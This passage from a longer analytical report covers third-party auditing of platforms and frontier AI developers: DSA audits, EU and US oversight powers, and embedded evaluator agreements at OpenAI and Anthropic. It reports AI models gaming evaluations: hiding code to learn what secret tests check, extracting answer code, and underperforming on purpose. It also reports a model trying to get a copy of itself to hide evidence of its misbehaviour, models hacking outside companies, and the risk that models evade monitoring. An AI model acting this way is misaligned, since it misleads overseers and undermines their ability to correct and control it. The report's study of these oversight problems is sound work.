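The auditors were even more cautious about algorithms. In its report on YouTube, EY declined to give any assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and KPMG and Deloitte used similar wording elsewhere. EY explained that algorithms may not always work as intended and may reproduce their programmers' biases. Holznagel replies that this is a reason to test them.

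In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to methods that accountants developed for financial reporting. An accountant inspects documents, interviews managers and watches staff carry out a procedure. If a company's rule for approving payments works today, it will probably work tomorrow. But a recommendation algorithm changes constantly and shows different things to each user, so a correct document is weak evidence of what users see. In one earlier study, TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only that TikTok provides explanations would have passed the company despite these false ones.

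Solarova and colleagues recommend that official auditors run test accounts, as uninvited auditors already do. If official auditors also had the company's data, they could compare what a test account was shown with the company's record of why it was shown, which outside auditors cannot do.

### What the DSA auditors concluded

In the first round of Digital Services Act (DSA) audits, auditors found that companies had complied with more than 85% of their obligations on average, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*. KPMG's *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026) found that positive conclusions rose from 72% in the first round to 79% in the second, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. KPMG is one of the main DSA auditors, so some of these conclusions were its own.

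Yet KPMG also reports that in the second round, 19 platforms received a negative overall opinion and only one, Stripchat, received a fully positive one. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If an auditor reaches 50 separate conclusions and each has a 6% chance of being negative, the chance of at least one negative conclusion is about 95%. The overall opinion therefore hardly distinguishes one platform from another. The percentages are not much more informative, because they give a minor paperwork fault the same weight as a failure to protect children.

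The audits sometimes omitted the most important conclusions. EY gave no verdict on 14 of Facebook's obligations that the Commission was investigating, including the protection of minors and the management of systemic risks. EY said the Commission might hold evidence it had not seen. An industry group that includes the big accountancy firms had recommended this approach. Holznagel finds no basis for it in the DSA. The effect is perverse because the public loses an independent opinion on the matters that worried the regulator.

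X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, did not follow the recommendation. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, found that of the 19 first-round reports, only FTI's included negative conclusions on systemic risk. FTI found, for example, that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system affects those risks. X refused to act on these findings, citing the Commission's investigation, and hired the accountancy firm BDO for the following year. BDO belongs to the industry group and gave no verdict on the obligations under investigation.

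X may have had other reasons for the change. Companies are free to switch auditors, and some EU rules on financial audits require them to. But EY, KPMG and Deloitte did seventeen of the first nineteen audits, and the one firm that found serious fault with a client's risk management lost the client. Other auditors may conclude that reporting serious problems could lose them clients too.

OpenAI will soon have to hire an auditor too, because its DSA duties for ChatGPT begin in January 2027. The first group of companies came under the rules in August 2023 and published their audits about 15 months later. On the same schedule, the first audit of ChatGPT would appear in spring 2028. It would be useful only if the auditor tested the chatbot's answers as well as reviewing OpenAI's paperwork.

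### Inspectors the company does not choose

The EU's AI Act, a separate law from the DSA, lets a public authority inspect AI models directly. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, order a company to reduce risks, and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that this access can extend to source code.

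The EU AI Act also allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to test a model on its behalf. It can do this to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The panel had only recently met for the first time when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The appointed experts could run tests that no uninvited auditor can, such as testing a version of the model without its safeguards, and the company would have no say in choosing them.

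So far the Commission appears to have asked questions rather than tested models. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The AI Office has asked experts for advice on "embedded evaluations" of the most powerful models (European Commission, *Call for participants*), which suggests that it is still working out how to test them.

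The public may learn little from the Commission's tests. The AI Act requires the Commission to protect the trade secrets and other confidential information it obtains, and does not require it to publish test results. A serious problem might become public only through a fine or an order to restrict the model. If the Commission tested a model and found nothing wrong, the public might never know about the test.

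A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills in some of the detail. The companies that signed it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, agreed to have qualified outside evaluators test any model with systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. A company can skip outside testing if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

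Signatories also promise to give some independent evaluators free access to a model after release, and not to retaliate against those who follow the rules and publish what they find. This is close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed. But the company chooses the evaluators, and the full safety report goes to the AI Office. The public gets at most a summary, and only if publishing it would help assess or reduce systemic risks.

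### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Office, but the FTC can investigate AI companies under its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation it began that summer. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026).

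Unlike an auditor on contract, the FTC can make an executive answer questions under oath and compare what a company told the public with what its staff knew. These powers are useful for checking a company's claims about its internal practices. They are less useful for dangers the company never made claims about, because the FTC would then have to show that the practice itself was unfair.

FTC investigations are normally confidential, and the agency doesn't have to issue a report. The public usually learns what the agency found when it sues, settles or announces that it has closed the case. The agency's choice of targets can also be political, as its blocked demand to Media Matters suggests. A power to inspect AI companies therefore needs protection from political misuse as well as from the companies' influence.

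### Disclosure without an audit in California and New York

Neither of the two best-known American state laws on frontier AI requires an audit. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies most of its duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law does not require them to use any.

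Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law protects whistleblowers and forbids false statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The incident reports are exempt from public records requests, so the public sees only an anonymised yearly summary.

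New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It largely follows California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and it sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them.

Both laws lead developers to make claims that an auditor could check, such as a promise to run certain tests before every release. But the states will mostly depend on whistleblowers, incidents and the companies' own reports to learn that a developer has broken such a promise. In 2024, California's legislature had passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits from 2026, but Newsom vetoed it.

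### Rival proposals in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would create licensed "independent verification organisations", private bodies that judge whether a developer's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue for the bill by pointing to incidents that the public knows about only because companies disclosed them. For example, in July 2026 Anthropic searched its records and discovered that its models had hacked three other companies months earlier. A contractor had mistakenly given a test environment internet access, and nobody had noticed the break-ins at the time.

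This is good evidence that voluntary disclosure is not enough, since a company cannot disclose what it has not detected. A verifier might have found the break-ins by searching the logs, but would have missed them if it had read only the safety framework. Freedman and Hadfield do not say how much access verifiers would have, or what a developer would have to do after a bad finding.

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence. The government could block a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Evaluators could hardly ever meet that standard, because a test that reveals a dangerous ability seldom shows that a catastrophe is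 about to happen. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further the next month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He called for a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories, and a government power to block risky training. The government could then act before a dangerous model existed, without waiting for evidence of an imminent catastrophe. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Amodei had already said in September that evaluators working inside Anthropic would get access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

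The three plans would give outside evaluators different kinds of influence. The FRONTIER Act relies on the verifier, so the rules for licensing verifiers matter most. Anthropic's draft leaves evaluators unlicensed and makes their findings hard to act on. Amodei's November plan relies on the government, which would need enough expertise to know when to stop a training run. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called that plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would serve the companies it regulates. Large developers could afford the assessments more easily than small ones, but the October draft, which asked much less of developers, would have served Anthropic's interests at least as well.

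### Who should choose and pay the auditor

Freedman and Hadfield want private verification to become an industry of its own. Insurers might start to cover AI risks if they had an assessment they could trust. Most expertise in frontier AI safety is now inside the companies that build the models, and a steady market for outside checks could draw some of it out. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. Few governments could hire that many specialists at the salaries AI companies pay.

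In the United States, a public agency makes the final decision on a new aircraft or drug, so Freedman and Hadfield's comparisons with those industries don't quite support a private market. Financial auditing is a closer parallel, because companies hire private firms to check their accounts, but its history is not encouraging. Arthur Andersen earned large audit and consulting fees from the energy company Enron, which overstated its profits by $1.5 billion.

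Raji and colleagues reviewed research on audits in many industries and found strong evidence that audits are worse when the audited party chooses and pays the auditor. Car owners who can pick their inspector pick lenient ones. In a two-year randomised trial of environmental audits in Gujarat, India, auditors reported pollution more accurately when their pay came from a central fund instead of the factory. The trial also assigned auditors to factories at random and rechecked some of their readings, so the source of the money does not explain the whole improvement, but a regulator could copy all three measures.

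Auditors can also become too familiar with the companies they inspect. An analysis of almost 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient with places they had inspected before. Requiring companies to change auditors regularly could help, but the evidence is mixed, because a new auditor needs time to understand the company. At a frontier AI developer, a new team might need months to learn how the company trains and tests its models.

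Accreditation can make up for some of these weaknesses. Of the schemes that Raji and colleagues class as third-party audits, all those that let companies choose and pay their auditors also required accreditation. After Enron, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. One study found that auditors the board could inspect did better work than those it could not. Raji and colleagues propose a similar board for AI, which could set standards, punish bad auditors, require rotation and ban auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit.

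Auditors also need a legal right of access. In the other industries surveyed, they could enter premises or read confidential records. Even then, a company can influence what auditors find. Patients at 205 English hospitals reported cleaner wards during inspections. A study of the accountancy firm PwC's factory inspections attributed missed violations partly to managers who had screened the documents and interviewees beforehand.

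Public inspectors can fail for other reasons. The New York department that found one problem where the Comptroller found 17 had no financial tie to the employers, but it had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology experts. Moving audits from private firms to a government office would remove the conflict of interest, but the office would still need competent staff.

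A law could combine the two by letting a regulator assign accredited private auditors and pay them from a fund financed by all developers. Auditors would then not lose their next contract for reporting bad news. Ofcom's power to appoint the expert and bill the company is close to this, and it would have kept X from replacing FTI with an auditor of its choice.

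## Evaluators working inside AI companies by agreement

Auditors need an AI company's permission to see inside it unless a regulator has assigned them. A company that agrees can let them test versions of a model that the public never uses, read the reasoning the model writes before it answers, examine training records and talk to staff. The company still decides most of what they see and for how long, and it usually has a say in what they publish.

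### Testing a nearly finished model

Until recently, companies mostly invited evaluators to test a model shortly before its release. METR published an evaluation of this kind for GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026. OpenAI gave METR API access to the final model and to a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up Codex and updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about key safety claims.

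METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, a measure of how long a software task it can manage. METR gives a model tasks of different lengths, where the length is the time a skilled person needs, and fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the length of the task, and β sets how quickly the chance drops as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

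GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often, and METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests would check. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depends almost entirely on how it counts these cheating attempts.

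| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

Long tasks matter most because they determine where the curve drops to 50%. Suppose ten tasks take people about 30 hours each, and the model solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. If METR discards the tasks where the model cheated, the rate is 60%, but it is based on only five tasks. The first rate puts the horizon below 30 hours, and the other two put it above.

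METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of existing ones. This inference is reasonable, but it relies partly on benchmark scores that came from OpenAI.

OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model had tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such incidents, since a company that catches clumsy misconduct would probably also notice a model systematically seeking power. But METR adds that if the next model appears to misbehave less, it may have improved, or it may have learned to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. METR says that an evaluation just before release cannot determine which,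 because that would require deep access to internal systems.

### The company's right to approve the report

METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says they had an informal understanding that the review would only check for confidential material, and that METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of it. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. This openness makes the post more credible, although readers have to take METR's word about what happened during the review.

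OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. Assessors need OpenAI's written approval before they publish. Confidential information includes unreleased models, their outputs, any work that assessors base on them, and the terms of the contract. A model counts as unreleased if the public can't use it on the day the assessor wants to publish. If an assessor discovered that an experimental model gives expert help with making a pathogen, and OpenAI shelved the model, the assessor would need OpenAI's permission to tell anyone. Secrecy may be sensible for the details of the pathogen, but the contract also covers the fact that OpenAI built such a model.

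OpenAI reviews publications for both confidentiality and factual accuracy. The accuracy check is more open to dispute because a company and its assessor can disagree about whether an unwelcome finding is accurate.

OpenAI offers all its assessors payment that does not depend on their results, and calls them third parties whether or not they accept it. Under Cen and Alur's narrower definition, only an assessor who declines payment can be a third-party auditor. METR declines payment but accepts free use of companies' models. It lists 15 published evaluations since 2023, 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose Chinese developers publish the weights, so METR could test them without asking permission.

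Cooperation can also improve a company's own tests. Before OpenAI released its open models, gpt-oss, in 2025, it tested whether a criminal could train them further to help with biological or cyber attacks. Few outside organisations have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked assessors to review its methods and results instead. It changed the experiment in response to some of their recommendations and explained why it rejected others. A review like this can catch a badly designed test, but it relies on the company's account of what happened during the test.

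### What a test of the final model misses

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators who see only the final version of a model start too late, because a dangerous model could do serious harm inside the company long before release, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model. The model may also recognise that it is being tested. When Apollo Research examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it found strong signs of evaluation awareness and evidence that the model sometimes underperformed on purpose.

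Evaluators also often have little time. Apollo had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them.

Apollo's main example is the breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's timeline starts on 7 May 2026, when the company began a training run for an unreleased experimental model. Willison (2026), a software developer, suspects that the breach happened mainly because the model was still in training, when a model learns to do whatever earns it a reward. Evaluators who waited for the finished model could not have prevented the breach.

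OpenAI let two outside evaluators investigate afterwards, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). One was METR. Three former OpenAI employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, call the investigation unprecedented in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* and write that the company was working out its internal policies as it went along.

The investigators could learn things that no uninvited auditor could, but OpenAI did not let them query the main model involved, so they could not put it in a similar situation to see whether it would attack again. The UK AI Security Institute later ran this kind of test on Claude Mythos 5. OpenAI could also have altered any logs it gave the investigators.

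METR had already tried to look beyond single models in its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which drew on non-public information from AI companies. The questionnaire that OpenAI updated for the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation came from this project. Evaluators can use a questionnaire to ask about matters that no test of a model would reveal, such as how a company monitors its own AI agents, but the answers are only the company's claims.

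### The promises of September 2026

The details of the Hugging Face breach alarmed the AI industry, and its leaders began to promise evaluators much deeper access. Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also called for embedded evaluators.

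Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter asks companies to choose evaluators they do not own and have no other significant business with. It asks each company to take in several organisations with different expertise, let them report where they disagree, and not sue them over unflattering conclusions. It also asks that evaluators' funding not depend on pleasing the company, and sets conditions on access and publication.

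Miles Brundage, Stephen Casper and Joy Buolamwini, whose research on audits appears in earlier sections, signed. Staff of METR and the non-profit research lab Transluce also signed, and both organizations would benefit from better access. Most of the conditions are close to what Raji and colleagues found in other industries, so this interest doesn't make them unreasonable.

OpenAI set out its own plan on 22 September. It wants assessors to examine its "safety cases", which are structured arguments that the company is managing the risks of some activity adequately (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Each safety case consists of specific claims that evidence can test. One claim might be that OpenAI's monitors would catch an AI agent that tried to copy its own weights. Assessors would ask whether the evidence supports such claims and whether staff kept to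 the conditions that the safety case sets. This gives an audit a clear standard, but the company writes it and could leave out a risk it had not thought of. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, and the right to request redactions.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic said publicly that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. It cited two unnamed people familiar with the discussions.

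According to Reuters, the companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to their rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees observe the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator from being embedded at two companies at once. The fear is understandable, because an evaluator who studies how OpenAI trains its models would learn a lot that Anthropic would like to know. But the details a company most wants to protect often show how risky a model is. For example, a new training method that makes a model's reasoning harder to read is both a trade secret and a safety problem.

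### Three dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who were accused of sharing confidential material (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*). Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also taken part in it.

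OpenAI said publicly that an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

The researchers dispute this. Korbak told reporters that OpenAI had objected to the way he communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was his job. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak and colleagues write that he tried to follow the policies in force at the time. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning readable. He says senior colleagues supported the work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had permission to use an executive's email account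 for recruiting, and IT staff had failed to remove her access when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking a story about new model designs to the press.

OpenAI answered the letter with an internal memo and a public statement (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The letter's account and OpenAI's could both be partly true. OpenAI may have had rules that the researchers broke, and those rules may have been unclear during an unprecedented investigation. Outsiders cannot judge because OpenAI holds the emails and its investigators' findings.

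Whoever is right, the dismissals could make embedded evaluation harder. Evaluators depend on employees who will explain a confusing log or mention a test that went badly. After seeing METR's contact lose his job, a cautious employee may say as little as possible. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This is slightly too strong, because California requires incident reports, though the public sees little of them.

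Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR or to give auditors much less access. OpenAI kept working with METR, but whether it reduced auditors' access became the main dispute about the agreements it signed in November.

### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first embedded evaluators, each with a different task.

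Apollo Research is looking for signs that models secretly work against their developers. It has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter project that reviews OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating. This table compares both projects' terms with the Forum's conditions.

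| | AI Evaluator Forum's minimum | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | None set | Four months, with six people | Six weeks from early December |
| Material | Whatever senior employees use for comparable risk assessments | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents |
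| Talking to staff | Candid, one-to-one conversations | Approved employees; others only after telling OpenAI | Not mentioned in its published terms |
| Publication | Full editorial control, with time-limited redactions for a few protected interests | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | One report; OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
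| Disclosing limits | Openness about access and terms | May explain its conditions and how redactions affect its conclusions | May report what OpenAI refused and how restrictions affected its conclusions |

METR's first task concerns OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for doing tasks well. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. It can question versions of the model saved during the run, read transcripts and monitoring records, and set its own priorities within the agreed limits. Earlier in 2026, METR tested how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents and found gaps. The two have preliminarily agreed on another assessment of that monitoring.

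Goodfire studies the inner workings of models. It shares its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He has a point, because Goodfire's task is to help OpenAI debug training runs, while auditors tell outsiders whether a claim is true.

These terms are an important improvement on the 2025 contracts because they let Transluce and Apollo tell the public what they could not see. The older contracts made their own terms confidential. If Transluce asks for the results of a particular training run and OpenAI refuses, Transluce can report the refusal. Transluce can also take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the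 staff it sends.

The limits on publication are still wide. The Forum would allow redactions only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce also covers "other non-public information", which includes most of what an embedded evaluator learns. Transluce will examine at least one internal-only model, but its public report can discuss only released models. A company's newest internal models may be its most capable, and Apollo considers them dangerous long before release.

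Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has an unusual rule about publishing what employees say. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this if it finds independent proof, such as a gap in the logs. Otherwise it needs OpenAI to confirm the statement formally. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that and explain how it limits its conclusions. The rule is fair in that an engineer can misremember, but it works less well for the most useful remarks, which are about things that left no record.

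Critics told NPR that the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Korbak wrote that OpenAI was quietly abandoning "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who runs the work at OpenAI, said the company was giving evaluators deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

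The critics are right that the promise has not been met. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz agrees with the critics but still welcomes the programme, because he thinks the evaluators are credible and OpenAI let them in voluntarily.

### Anthropic and the other companies

Anthropic, which made the first pledge, has also worked with METR, and their partnership produced an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. In November, METR published a report on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up the development of new models. According to NPR, the report raised concerns about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself, and some people called for new regulation. Testing a released model could not have provided this evidence, because it doesn't show how much faster a company's own researchers work.

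The report is a good example of what cooperation can add. METR now proposes that developers work with it to examine their internal incidents and whether training may be hiding evidence of worse behaviour, assess whether their AI agents could do serious harm undetected, and estimate how much AI is accelerating their progress.

Anthropic's record on publication is less clear because, according to Reuters, it privately sought control over publication. Amodei has since proposed a law that would make embedded evaluation less dependent on each company's goodwill.

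There is less evidence of such agreements at the other companies. METR's list of partnership evaluations contains only models from OpenAI and Anthropic, though xAI has given METR access to its models. Musk, Hassabis and Nadella publicly supported embedded evaluators in September, but that does not settle who the evaluators would be, what they would see or what they could publish.

### One part of one model's training

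Apollo publicly complained about its access less than three weeks after OpenAI announced its programme. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) describes the dispute.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called the statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He was also disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence the decision while the two sides were still talking. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said more generally that the company had acted on safety as well as talked about it.

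OpenAI's announcement had listed four claims for Apollo to assess:

- training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control;
- demanding tests do not provoke subversion;
- models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally;
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

A study of one part of one model's training could provide some evidence about the first and perhaps the fourth, but almost none about internal use. Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access "is insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment".

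Chen's word "initial" could mean that OpenAI intended to start with a little access and add more later, since it had always planned two stages. But for the first stage OpenAI had already promised "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints", along with monitoring systems and the behaviour they had flagged. If Meinke describes the offer correctly, it is narrower than that. OpenAI could answer that "selected" lets it choose, and that Apollo had accepted an agreement that left it this choice. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had earlier said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

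The two sides were still negotiating when they made these statements, and Faisal reported no settlement on 5 December. Apollo's right to discuss its limits has already been useful, because the public learned of the problem in the first month rather than in the final report. However, Apollo needs OpenAI's agreement to get more access, and Chen's reaction suggests that public criticism could make that agreement harder to reach.

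### From access to evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), published less than two weeks after Altman's promise, warns in its title against judging these programmes by what evaluators are allowed to see. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly cautions that evaluators may achieve little if they have too few resources or if their findings don't influence the company's decisions. Apollo therefore wants each assessment to verify or disprove a specific safety claim and to end in a public report.

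A public report that finds no problem can be strong or weak evidence, depending on the agreement behind it. Suppose readers think there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious hidden flaw. Let d be the chance that evaluators find the flaw if it exists, and q the chance that they can publish it. If evaluators never raise false alarms, the chance that the flaw exists despite a clean report is

0.2 × (1 − dq) / (0.2 × (1 − dq) + 0.8)

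If evaluators have broad access and full freedom to publish (d = 0.8 and q = 1), a clean report reduces the chance that the system has the flaw from 20% to about 5%. If the company can block half of the findings that reveal the flaw, the chance is still 13%. If the evaluators also have so little access that they would find the flaw only one time in five, the chance is 18%, so readers learn almost nothing from the report.

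The right to disclose limits helps when a company blocks publication of a flaw, because the evaluator can still write that redactions affected its conclusions. Readers will then know that the report isn't clean. In the calculation, this has the same effect as raising q to 1. Such a disclosure may not work for internal-only models, because a warning that Transluce had left out something important about one could itself count as publishing a result.

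Disclosure helps much less when evaluators have narrow access. If they would find the flaw only one time in five, a clean report still leaves about a 17% chance that it exists, even when they can publish everything. They can tell readers that their access was narrow, as Apollo has done, but they can't report a flaw they had no chance to find. Transluce's six weeks end in mid-January 2027, and Apollo's four months cannot end before mid-March. To judge the reports, readers will need to know which claims the evaluators tested and whether they saw enough to disprove any that were false.
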